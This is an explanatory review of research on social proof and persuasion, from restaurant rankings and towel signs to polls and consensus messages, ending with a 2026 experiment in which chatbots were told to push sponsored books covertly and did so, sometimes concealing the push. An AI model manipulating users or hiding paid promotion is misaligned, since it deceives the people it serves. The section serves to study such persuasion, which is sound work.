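About a fifth of the dining parties answered a short questionnaire after the meal. The share who were "very satisfied" was 8 to 9 percentage points higher at tables with the ranking than at tables without a plaque. The sample dishes made no significant difference. About 35% of all diners were very satisfied, so the increase is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. On this evidence, the ranking changed diners' opinions of the meal more than their orders.

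Cai and colleagues couldn't tell whether the ranking had led people to better dishes or had just made choosing easier. People may also enjoy a dish more when they believe others like it, which would conflict with Krumme and colleagues' interpretation of Music Lab. The result comes from only 644 questionnaires at the branches with rankings, so its size is much less certain than the size of the effect on orders.

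### When popularity is good evidence

Following the crowd can be a sensible way to choose. Suppose a reader is deciding between two unfamiliar novels, A and B. Ten earlier readers each relied on their own judgement, with a 60% chance of picking the better book, and seven of them picked A. The probability of this result is proportional to 0.6⁷ × 0.4³ if A is better and to 0.4⁷ × 0.6³ if B is better. Dividing one by the other gives

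(0.6 / 0.4)⁴ ≈ 5

so the result is about five times as likely if A is the better book. A reader who started with no preference should now think there is about an 83% chance that A is better, and should buy it.

Another reader loves B's author and initially put the odds that B was better at 20 to 1. The same evidence reduces those odds to about 4 to 1, so this reader still buys B. Both readers should give the seven choices the same weight, but the choices change only the undecided reader's purchase. Popularity should therefore affect purchases most where preferences are weak, as they were for Music Lab's unknown bands.

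The restaurant experiment offers modest support for this. People who had eaten at the chain six or more times responded less to the ranking, but the difference was only 0.4 points and was significant only when Cai and colleagues set the cutoff at six visits. They note that the person who paid and answered the questionnaire may not have chosen the dishes, which would hide some of the difference.

The calculation with the novels assumes the earlier readers chose independently. If two people bought A and five others copied them, the seven sales are little better evidence than two. Salganik and Watts call this a paradox because download counts gave each participant useful information, but when people acted on it, the final counts became a poorer guide to the songs' appeal than independent choices would have been.

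Popularity is also a better guide when it comes from people with similar tastes. Dante's acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half of the chart in six of eight worlds when the audience was mostly teenagers, but with the older audience it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Strong sales of a 600-page history of canals are also better evidence that the book is good than equal sales of a thriller on display in every airport, because more people are likely to buy the thriller whatever its quality.

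### Hotel towels

Researchers have repeated the hotel towel experiment often enough to show how reliable such effects are, although reusing a towel isn't a purchase. The original study, *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008), tested two bathroom signs. One asked guests to help save the environment, and the other invited them to join their fellow guests, almost 75% of whom reused their towels. Among 433 guests, 35.1% reused a towel after the environmental appeal and 44.1% after the message about other guests, a difference of 0.23 SD.

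In a second experiment, Goldstein and colleagues varied whom the sign described. Towel reuse was 49.3% when the sign described previous guests in the same room, 42.8% on average when it described other groups, and 37.2% with the environmental appeal. Guests who stayed in one room know no more about towels than guests who stayed in another, so the higher reuse with the same-room sign is hard to explain as learning from evidence. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people are used to following local norms because these are usually the most relevant.

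In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the study in two German hotels. In the larger experiment, with 724 observations, 81.9% of guests reused a towel after a message about other guests and 83.7% after the environmental appeal. Referring to guests who had stayed in the same room reduced reuse from 85.6% to 78.0%, the opposite of the American result. The claim that 75% of guests took part was probably higher than people expected, since participants in a pilot survey had guessed 46% on average. But more than 80% of guests already reused their towels, so few were left to persuade.

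Bohner and Schlüter also describe an experiment by Schultz and colleagues at an American resort, with almost 400 observations per condition. A sign telling guests that most others reused their towels had no effect unless it also told them that guests thought saving energy was important. Another team found that messages about other guests worked no better overall than an environmental appeal in alpine resorts in Austria and Switzerland.

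Scheibehenne et al. (2016) pooled the guests from seven towel-reuse studies as though they had all taken part in one experiment, and calculated that the data were about 37 times more likely if the messages worked than if they didn't. Carlsson et al. (2017) showed that such pooling can mislead, because the hotels differed in how many guests reused towels anyway and in how many saw each sign. The pooled effect went up when they added a third study, even though that study's effect was smaller than those of the first two.

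The average effect across the studies was a log odds ratio of 0.226, enough to raise towel reuse from 40% to about 46%, or 0.14 SD. The evidence became inconclusive when Carlsson et al. allowed the true effect to differ even slightly between hotels.

| Behaviour | Without popularity information | With popularity information | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to the top song, random order | about 8% | about 20% | 0.6 SD |
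| Listening to the top song, sorted list | about 8% | almost 50% | 1.4 SD |
| Ordering a top-five dish | 16.2% | 18.3% to 19.4% | 0.08 to 0.12 SD |
| Reusing a towel, United States | 35.1% | 44.1% | 0.23 SD |
| Reusing a towel, Germany | 83.7% | 81.9% | −0.07 SD |

The effect was largest where people could try the options for free and knew nothing about them, and much smaller where they were paying for dinner. The settings differed in both cost and familiarity, and in many other ways, so the table can't show how much each factor mattered.

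### Nudges and publication bias

Popularity cues are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves people free to choose. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. That average is about four times the effect of the restaurant ranking.

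Such an average can be far too high if journals prefer positive results, as the American towel study illustrates. It had 433 guests in two groups of roughly equal size, so a difference had to be about nine points to be statistically significant, and the researchers found almost exactly that. If the true difference were three points, most experiments of this size would find nothing significant, and those that did would report a difference of about nine points or more. If journals published only the significant results, readers would think the effect was at least three times its real size. This makes the weaker replications less surprising, though it doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke.

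Statisticians try to correct for the missing studies. A selection model estimates how much less likely nonsignificant results are to be published, and gives more weight to the kinds of results that seem to be missing. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes two such corrections to the work of Mertens and colleagues. Szászi and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.01 SD. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several models and got 0.04 SD.

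Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions means little, whether corrected or not. Maier's team agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the differences between studies are important. They had already written in their original letter, quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022), that effects varied in every domain except finance, so some nudges might work even though the average one doesn't. The 0.04 SD figure covers many kinds of nudge, including changed default options and reminders, and is not an estimate of the effect of popularity cues alone.

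Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similarly negative conclusion about attempts to change climate-related behaviour without incentives, again after adjusting for publication bias. The towel studies may be less affected by this bias. Carlsson et al. found no sign of it among the seven studies, most of which had reported non-significant results, although such tests can easily miss bias in so few studies.

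The restaurant result is also more reliable than the original towel result, because the experiment was much larger. A rise of about 1.2 points would have been statistically significant, and even the lower estimate was 2.1 points. About 0.1 SD is therefore the most credible of these figures for a paid purchase, though it comes from a single restaurant chain where half of the diners surveyed had eaten more than ten times. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, whole AI conversations raised support for petitions by slightly more, 0.15 SD.

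## Majority opinion and personal opinion in polls and consensus messages

In the opinion version of the restaurant experiment, people privately learn what most others think and then give their own opinion. This is much closer to reading a chatbot's answer than the situation Asch's students were in.

### Poll figures and support for a policy

Political scientists use the term "bandwagon effect" for people moving towards a candidate or policy because they learn that it is popular. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, looked for this effect in an online survey of 234 Americans in the winter of 2011–12. The survey covered three policies: reducing troop numbers in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements in the Americas, and public funding of election campaigns. Participants gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for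 each policy in a referendum. After fifteen questions on other subjects, they saw the percentage of Americans who supported a policy and answered the question about it again.

The survey described this percentage as an average of the best available polls, but it was chosen at random from multiples of 5 between 20% and 80%. Participants learned the true figures only at the end. So, purely by chance, some people believed that a policy was very popular while others believed that few people wanted it.

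| Policy | Effect of showing 80% instead of 20% | Margin of error | Effect of a figure 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 points | ±8.4 | 4.5 points |
| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | ±8.1 | 2.1 points |
| Public money for campaigns | 3.5 points | ±8.4 | 1.2 points |
| All three together | 8.1 points | ±4.4 | 2.7 points |

The overall effect is 8.1 points (0.25 SD), but it comes from a 60-point difference in the poll figure. Few real polls differ that much from what people expect. If a user expects 50% of people to support a tax and learns from a chatbot that 70% do, the difference is 20 points. At the same rate, the user's own support would rise by 2.7 points (0.08 SD).

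The effect was largest for free trade, but the differences between issues may be due to chance. The effect for free trade was 10 points larger than for campaign funding, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest three plausible reasons for a larger effect on free trade: the issue didn't divide Democrats from Republicans, more people started out near the middle of the scale, and people had little idea what others thought about it. In a follow-up survey, the median guess was that exactly 50% of Americans supported more free trade agreements, compared with 71% for reducing troops and 35% for publicly funded campaigns.

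There is better evidence that the strength of a person's existing opinion matters. Across all three policies, people who had put their chance of voting yes at 50 moved by about 19 points when the poll figure went from 20% to 80%. Those who started at 25 or 75 moved by about 9 points, and those who started at 0 or 100 barely moved. The scale may explain some of this, since someone already at 100 can't go higher. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier example of the two novels, where the same sales figures changed the undecided reader's purchase but not the devoted fan's.

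Everyone in the experiment saw a poll figure, so the result is harder to apply to a chatbot that says "most people support this". High figures may have raised support for a policy, or low figures may have reduced it, and only the first would make the chatbot's statement persuasive. The figures may also have acted as anchors, because people's numerical answers tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, and these participants saw a percentage just before choosing a number from 0 to 100. If anchoring contributed, the effect of learning what other people think is smaller than 8.1 points.

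### Competing explanations for the bandwagon effect

Rothschild and Malhotra describe three ways a poll could change someone's opinion of a policy. People may want to be on the popular side (normative influence). They may take the majority's view as evidence that the policy is good (informational influence). Or they may expect the policy to become law and talk themselves into liking it to avoid the discomfort of opposing something inevitable.

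All three predict that support will rise with the poll figure, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. Writing for the politics site Good Authority, Rothschild and Malhotra left the mechanism to future research. The larger effect on undecided people is consistent with informational influence, but undecided people also give up the least by joining the popular side.

*Everybody Follows the Crowd?* offers more direct evidence of informational influence in elections. It reports that people who believed most voters favoured a candidate also thought the candidate more competent, and that polls influenced their preferences through this judgement. Other voters might know something about a candidate's competence, but their opinions may be weaker evidence of whether a tax is fair.

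### Why polls rarely start a cascade

Reviews of this research support a small effect. The encyclopedia entry *Bandwagon Effect* (Schmitt-Beck, 2016) concludes that bandwagon effects exist but have usually been rather weak and dependent on particular conditions, and that careful studies had only recently demonstrated them. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior* reports that much of the older work used small samples of whoever was available, but that newer studies designed to isolate cause and effect have confirmed the bandwagon effect in several countries. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) adds evidence that news reports of majority support for a policy can increase conformity under some conditions.

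Correlations can make the effect look much larger than it is. In Rothschild and Malhotra's follow-up survey of 500 people, those who thought a policy was 10 points more popular were 7 to 10 points more supportive of it. In the experiment, showing people a figure 10 points higher raised their support by only about 1.4 points. Much of the correlation probably arises because people assume that others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A chatbot company that found the same correlation among its users could not conclude that the chatbot's claims about public opinion had persuaded them.

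The title of Rothschild and Malhotra's paper raises the possibility that polls are self-fulfilling. Suppose some event raises support for a policy by 10 points and everyone hears about it in the next poll. At the experiment's rate of 0.135 points for every point in the poll, support rises by another 1.35 points. The poll after that reports this increase, which adds another 0.18 points, and so on. The total is

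10 + 1.35 + 0.18 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.135) ≈ 11.6

The polls therefore add about 1.6 points to the original 10, and the process then stops. Even at the higher rate for free trade, the total is only about 13 points. Support would keep growing only if each extra point in the poll raised it by a full point or more. Rothschild and Malhotra mention that a bandwagon effect might have contributed to the rise in American support for gay marriage from 37% to 58% in under ten years. By this calculation, the effect could account for about 3 of the 21 points.

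In Music Lab, visible download counts made popular songs more popular and led separate audiences to different hits. LSE EUROPP describes a study that looked for similar feedback in opinions on issues including vaccination and refugees. But people who saw a poll of others' opinions gave much the same opinions as people who didn't, and opinion did not drift further and further from where it started. Among those who saw the vaccination poll, people who revised their beliefs about what others thought also tended to move towards the majority. This is weaker evidence of a bandwagon effect, because people weren't randomly assigned to revise their beliefs, and those willing to rethink one thing may be willing to rethink another.

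These results are compatible with the American experiment. A real poll might differ from what people expected by 10 points on average, which should move their opinions by about 1.4 points. An ordinary survey could easily miss a change that small.

### Expert agreement on climate change

The most thoroughly tested claim about expert agreement is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) reports an experiment on this claim with 10,527 online participants in 27 countries. About a third read the 97% statement, a third read an unrelated control message, and a third read the 97% statement along with a second one, that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis.

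Većkalov and colleagues then asked participants what they thought scientists believed, what they believed themselves, and whether they supported public action on climate change. The table compares people who read only the 97% statement with the control group.

| Outcome | Standardised effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 SD | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 SD | 0.04 to 0.15 |
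| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 SD | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 SD | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 SD | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The consensus message changed people's perception of what scientists think roughly five times as much as it changed their own belief that humans cause climate change. Support for public action changed little if at all. Većkalov and colleagues calculated that the data on public action were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had one. This is only weak evidence for no effect, but an effect much larger than 0.08 standard deviations looks unlikely.

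The meta-analysis *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 SD and belief in the facts by 0.12 SD. The effects were similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

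The effect on perceived agreement is large partly because participants had just read the 97% figure when the survey asked what percentage of scientists agreed, and they could repeat it without believing it. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Većkalov and colleagues cite other experiments in which the change was still detectable days or weeks later.

The small effect on belief may also reflect what participants already thought. Before reading the message, they guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed. The message told most of them that a large majority was even larger, which isn't much of a reason to change one's mind. They were also younger and better educated than the general public, so many probably accepted climate change already. Those who began with lower estimates did increase their belief in climate change more. But there was no clear sign of a similar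 pattern for belief in human causes, worry or support for public action, so the effects might not be much larger with a less informed audience.

The second statement, about a crisis, raised participants' estimates of the share of experts who saw a crisis by 0.23 SD compared with the control group. But people who read it were no more likely to believe in a crisis themselves than people who had read only the 97% statement. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants already knew fairly accurately how many experts agreed, or that 88% was not high enough to convince them.

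In this experiment, people on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of the agreement more than others did, because they had started further from the correct figure. This is evidence against the common worry that consensus messages will backfire with people who distrust the experts. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left were likely to change theirs more.

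The result for public action is weak evidence about the effect of a claim such as "most economists oppose this tax". Climate scientists can agree that humans are warming the planet without agreeing on a carbon tax, so participants had to take several further steps to get from the message to the policy. The economists' view is about the tax itself, so it might have more effect.

### A random first vote on online comments

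Polls and consensus messages describe large numbers of people, but a single vote can also influence opinion. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a social news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone for comparison. Users couldn't tell that the first vote was part of an experiment.

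Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, found that an extra up-vote on a comment made further positive ratings 32% more likely. As later votes built on earlier ones, comments that had received the extra up-vote ended up with scores 25% higher. A down-vote had no such lasting effect, because some users followed it while others voted the comment up to correct what they saw as an unfair rating, and the two reactions cancelled out.

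If 5% of viewers normally upvoted a comment, a 32% increase would raise this to 6.6%, an effect of 0.14 SD. If 20% normally did, the effect would be 0.21 SD, and either effect is considerable for one stranger's opinion.

A comment's score can rise without anyone liking it more, because the first vote might draw the attention of people who would have approved of it anyway. Taylor and the others checked for this by following the same users over time. The manipulated votes encouraged more voting, but the researchers found little evidence that these votes attracted especially positive people. Within groups of similar users, the share of votes that were positive went up, so Taylor concludes that changes of opinion account for at least part of the effect. The experiment measured opinion only through votes, so it couldn't establish whether a user who followed the crowd would have praised the comment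 to a friend.

The effect also depended on the subject. MIT News reports positive herding in stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those about economics, IT, fun or general news. This does not fit the expectation that people follow the crowd more on matters of taste than on political questions, because "fun" is probably the category closest to taste and "politics" the furthest from it. Some categories may have had too few comments to reveal an effect. People may also vote on political comments partly to support their side, in which case they could use an early up-vote to judge which side a comment was on.

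### Saudi men and their neighbours' opinions

Learning what others think can change what people do even when they already agree with the majority. In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and each man knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurately guessing how many others in their session agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

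Half of the men, chosen at random, learned how many in their session had really agreed. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who were not told, 23% chose the job service. The share was 9 points higher among those who learned the true figure, an effect of about 0.27 SD. All of the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

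Three to five months later, Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men again. Among the men who had received the information, 16% had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The shares whose wives had been to an interview were 6% and 1%. The experiment was too small to establish whether more of the wives were working.

A second experiment gave information directly to about 300 women whom a survey company was recruiting for a day's work. They could make calls from home or earn 20% more by interviewing people in shopping malls. Of the women who received no information, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who first read that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

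The information could change the men's behaviour without changing their opinions because it altered what they expected other people to think of them. Suppose a man values his wife's job at 15 units and expects to lose one unit of reputation for every 1% of neighbours who disapprove. If he thinks 20% disapprove, he expects to lose 20 units and won't sign her up. If he learns that only 13% do, he expects to lose 13 and will sign her up, even though he still values the job at 15.

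These invented numbers are close to the real misperception, since men who supported women's work underestimated their neighbours' support by an average of 6.7 points. At the rate Rothschild and Malhotra found, a poll that surprised people by that much would move their opinions by only about 0.03 SD. The effect on sign-ups was far larger, perhaps because many men had been waiting for social approval to do something they already favoured.

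Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again after giving them the information, so some may have changed their minds. But the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start. These men had little room to become more favourable, at least on a yes-or-no question. Sign-ups also seemed to rise among the 65 men who had been opposed, by 10.9 points from 10.7%, but the group was too small for the result to be statistically significant. Even a real increase might have come from concern for reputation, because these men had underestimated their neighbours' support the most.

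Such a large gap between what people think and what others believe they think can last only if people don't talk about the subject. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged others' opinions much more. The researchers also considered whether the men had merely given the answer they thought was expected. Support was 80% when they used a method that hid each person's answer among answers to other questions, and 82% when they asked directly. A later survey of male and female students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation, but found very different patterns when it asked about the effects of women's work on the family.

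A chatbot could have the same kind of influence. Someone who privately favours a new cycle lane, but thinks the whole street opposes it, might speak in favour at a council meeting after learning from a chatbot that most residents want it too. An experimenter who measured only the person's opinion of the lane would miss this effect.

### How much of a change in perceived norms carries over

The experiments can be set side by side if perceived norms, personal views and actions have separate columns.

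| Information | Perceived norm | Own view | Policy support or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll figure 20 points higher | not measured | n/a | 0.08 SD (intended vote) |
| 97% of climate scientists agree | 0.47 SD | 0.06 to 0.10 SD | 0.02 SD (support for public action) |
| Expert agreement, 43 experiments | 0.55 SD | 0.12 SD | n/a |
| Neighbours support women's work | rose, and stayed higher for months | not measured again | 0.27 SD (job service sign-ups) |

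In studies that measured both, people's own beliefs changed by about an eighth to a quarter as much as their perception of the norm. If chatbots work in the same way, a claim that raises the perceived popularity of a tax by 0.5 SD should raise the user's own support by roughly 0.06 to 0.12 SD. This prediction needs testing because the ratio comes from claims about experts' views on scientific facts, and a claim about ordinary people's views on a tax could easily have a smaller effect on personal opinion.

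The prediction also overlaps with the effect of the restaurant ranking, which was about 0.1 SD, so the poll figures do not suggest that social proof strongly affects purchases but has no effect on opinions. Both effects are small in these experiments, and a comparison between them depends heavily on how surprising the information was.

### What a majority is evidence of

There is still reason to expect majorities to be more persuasive about products than about policies, since other readers' enjoyment of a novel is fairly direct evidence that the next reader will enjoy it. Majority support for a sugar tax reflects a mixture of interests and priorities. Some people support the tax because they don't drink sugary drinks and won't have to pay it, and others because they care more about public health than about the price of soft drinks. Someone with different interests or priorities can accept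 that 70% support the tax and still reasonably oppose it.

Most political questions involve facts as well as values. Whether a sugar tax is fair may depend on a person's priorities, but whether it reduces sugar consumption is a question of fact, and a large group can be good at answering such questions. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out why in 1785. If each person has a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and everyone judges independently, the majority of a group of 1,001 people will be right about 74% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 people about 98% of the time.

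But by the same arithmetic, if each person has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority of 10,001 people will be wrong about 98% of the time. A large majority is strong evidence only if the average person does better than a coin toss, and people often share the same mistake. For example, 72% of participants in the 27-country experiment underestimated the agreement among climate scientists, and 92% of men in a national Saudi survey underestimated support for women working. People also don't usually form political opinions independently, since many follow the same news.

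Experts should do better on factual questions because each of them is more likely to be right. An economist who is right 80% of the time provides about as much evidence as a margin of 35 people among independent members of the public who are each right 51% of the time. The economist's odds of being right are 4 to 1, each member of the public's are about 1.04 to 1, and 1.04 to the 35th power is about 4. Experts also share training and assumptions, so the opinions of a hundred economists are not independent, but their agreement is still better evidence about the effects of a tax than a poll is.

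The experiments provide only weak evidence that expert agreement persuades people more than majority opinion does. The figure in the 97% message was on average 12 points higher than participants' own guesses. At the rate found in the American poll experiment, a 12-point surprise would move opinion by 0.05 SD. The climate message moved belief in human causes by twice that, but belief that climate change is real by only slightly more than 0.05 SD. The experiments differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

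Some people also have a reason to go along with a majority whether or not it is right. A voter who thinks governments should generally do what most citizens want might vote for the tax after learning that 70% favour it, while still considering it a bad idea. Rothschild and Malhotra asked people how they would vote in a referendum, so they would have recorded this voter as moving towards the majority.

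## A chatbot that sells books

A sales chatbot can tell customers what other people chose, as a restaurant's list of bestsellers does, but it can combine that fact with praise, advice and remarks about the customer's taste. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how strongly such conversations affect which book people pick. They also examined which sales techniques, including social proof, were associated with success.

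### Randomly sponsored books

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The titles came from two lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. (Logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay out its price in cash, but nobody knew that during the experiment.)

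A computer randomly chose a fifth of the books each reader saw and marked them as sponsored. On average, the sponsored books were therefore no better than the others and no better suited to the reader. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten results, with the two sponsored books first. The other four groups typed their requests to a chatbot, which found five books at a time and displayed them in a row. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

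In the placement version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but kept the catalogue's own descriptions. In the persuasion version, the model wrote a description of each book and was told to push readers strongly towards the sponsored one and never mention the sponsorship. In the labelled version, the model also tried to persuade readers, but they were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. In the concealed version, the model was told to persuade without arousing suspicion and to describe all the books at similar length.

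| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Effect compared with search | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | n/a | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 0.14 SD | 10.7% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 1.04 SD | 22.3% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 0.90 SD | 39.9% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 0.52 SD | 14.6% |

The 1.04 SD comes from the usual formula for yes-or-no choices. On a bell curve, 61.2% corresponds to a point 0.28 SD above the middle and 22.4% to a point 0.76 SD below it, so the two points are 1.04 SD apart. This effect is about ten times that of the restaurant ranking in Beijing.

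The placement version is a better baseline than the search page because its readers used the same chat window as the persuaded readers. Compared with placement, persuasion raised the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 34 points, or 0.90 SD. The chat window made little difference, since the 4.4-point gap between search and placement was not statistically significant. All five models were persuasive. The share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but the differences between models weren't significant after Salvi and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

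An effect this large is less surprising because most readers probably had only weak preferences among the books. They weren't paying, and five books that answer the same request are close substitutes. Music Lab's visitors were in a similar position, and visible download counts had an effect of about 0.6 SD on which songs they tried. The chatbot also had an advantage over any bestseller label because it wrote the descriptions of the competing books too.

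The label seems to have offered little protection, though the evidence is fairly imprecise. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, with a margin of error from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The labelled and concealed groups also took part about two weeks after the others, so comparing them with the persuasion group assumes the two sets of volunteers were alike.

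### Did readers notice, and did they want the book?

Only 22.3% of readers in the persuasion version said they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Even that figure overstates how many detected the persuasion, because about 11% said the same in the search and placement versions, where the descriptions were neutral. Those who noticed persuasion could usually tell which books were being promoted. On average, 80% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with 24% on the search page.

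Salvi and colleagues combined the two measures by scoring anyone who noticed nothing as zero. Average accuracy was then 17.9% with persuasion, 9.5% with concealed persuasion and 35.1% with labels. The last figure is surprisingly low for people who had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's advice. The question's wording may also have lowered the score, since readers might not describe openly labelled advertising as bias.

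Unlike most research on persuasion, the experiment also tested whether readers valued what they had chosen. After picking a book, each reader could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment's purpose, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again.

| Version | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 points |
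| Placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.7% | 33.8% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 points |

If readers had gone along with the chatbot without really wanting the book, more of them should have swapped it for a dollar. They didn't, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced them. In the terms psychologists use for conformity, this looks more like private acceptance than public compliance.

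But "conviction" may be too strong a word, because in every group more than 60% of readers preferred one dollar to a book that typically cost seven. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. Persuaded readers seem to have valued their books about as little as people who had used the search page valued theirs. The figures also include readers who resisted the chatbot and chose an unsponsored book.

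The drop after the explanation looks small as a share of all readers but larger as a share of those who had kept their book. In the persuasion group, about 152 readers had kept their book, and 26 of them (one in six) switched to the dollar, while five readers switched from the dollar to the book. On the search page, 10 of about 133 gave up their book. The drop was just as large among readers who had seen the labels all along. They may have ignored the labels, or an explanation that describes an experiment on manipulation may make anyone less keen on what they chose.

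### The models' use of social proof

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage its rivals. They count a description as social proof if it cites a book's popularity, readers' reactions or cultural impact as a reason to read it. Both "a beloved modern classic" and "an impressive 4.2 rating from over 50,000 readers" count, but simply stating that the book has a 4.0 rating doesn't.

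In the persuasion version, social proof appeared 33 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others, so the models used it as a sales technique. The researchers used a regression to test whether readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model relied more on social proof.

Imagine two conversations with the same model in the same version of the experiment. In both, the model is equally enthusiastic about the sponsored book, relates it equally often to the reader's tastes, and warns equally often about the rivals. The only difference is that in one of them it also says that readers adore the sponsored book. If conversations of that kind end with a sponsored choice more often, social proof gets a positive coefficient. Few real conversations match so neatly, so the regression estimates the contributions of all eleven strategies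 at once from the 1,207 conversations in the three persuasive versions:

chance of a sponsored choice = starting level + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

Each Δ measures how much more the model used one strategy for sponsored books than for others. It is 0 if the model used the strategy equally for both, and 1 if it did so for every sponsored book and no others. For strategies that criticize a book, the direction is reversed. The coefficient β is the estimated change in the chance that a sponsored book is chosen as Δ goes from 0 to 1. The starting level depends on the model and the version.

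| Strategy | Gap in use, in favour of sponsored books | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about rivals | 55 points | +20.9 points | 10.9 to 31.0 |
| Flat descriptions of rivals | 42 points | +18.9 points | 7.7 to 30.0 |
| Personalisation | 65 points | +11.8 points | 3.8 to 19.8 |
| Unverifiable claims of acclaim | 43 points | +4.3 points | −3.6 to 12.1 |
| Social proof | 33 points | −2.6 points | −10.9 to 5.7 |
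| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points | −8.0 points | −22.4 to 6.5 |

The gaps in use come from the persuasion version, and the coefficients come from all three persuasive versions combined. Three strategies clearly predicted a sponsored choice, and two of them worked by making the other books less attractive. Superlatives may have done badly only because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book, so the regression had few conversations without them for comparison.

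The best estimate for social proof is slightly negative, at −2.6. Multiplying it by the actual gap of 0.33 gives a contribution of about −0.9 points. The same calculation for warnings about rivals gives 0.55 × 20.9, or 11.5 points. At face value, these estimates imply that social proof contributed almost nothing to a very large effect.

But the interval for social proof extends to 5.7 points. When roughly half of readers choose a sponsored book, that is about 0.14 SD, slightly more than the effect of the restaurant ranking. The regression is therefore consistent with social proof working as well in the chatbot as on the menu.

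### Why the regression can't settle the question

The experiment randomized which books were sponsored and which version of the chatbot each reader used, but not what the model wrote. Suppose a reader asks for a history of beekeeping and the sponsored book is a thriller. Because the thriller is hard to present as a good match, the model writes that readers love it, and the reader picks something else. Enough conversations like this would make social proof look useless, or even harmful, when readers were actually rejecting books that didn't fit their requests. The effect of warnings could be exaggerated in the same way, because when competing books are poor matches, there is good reason for the model's reply to include a warning, but the reader might have avoided those books anyway.

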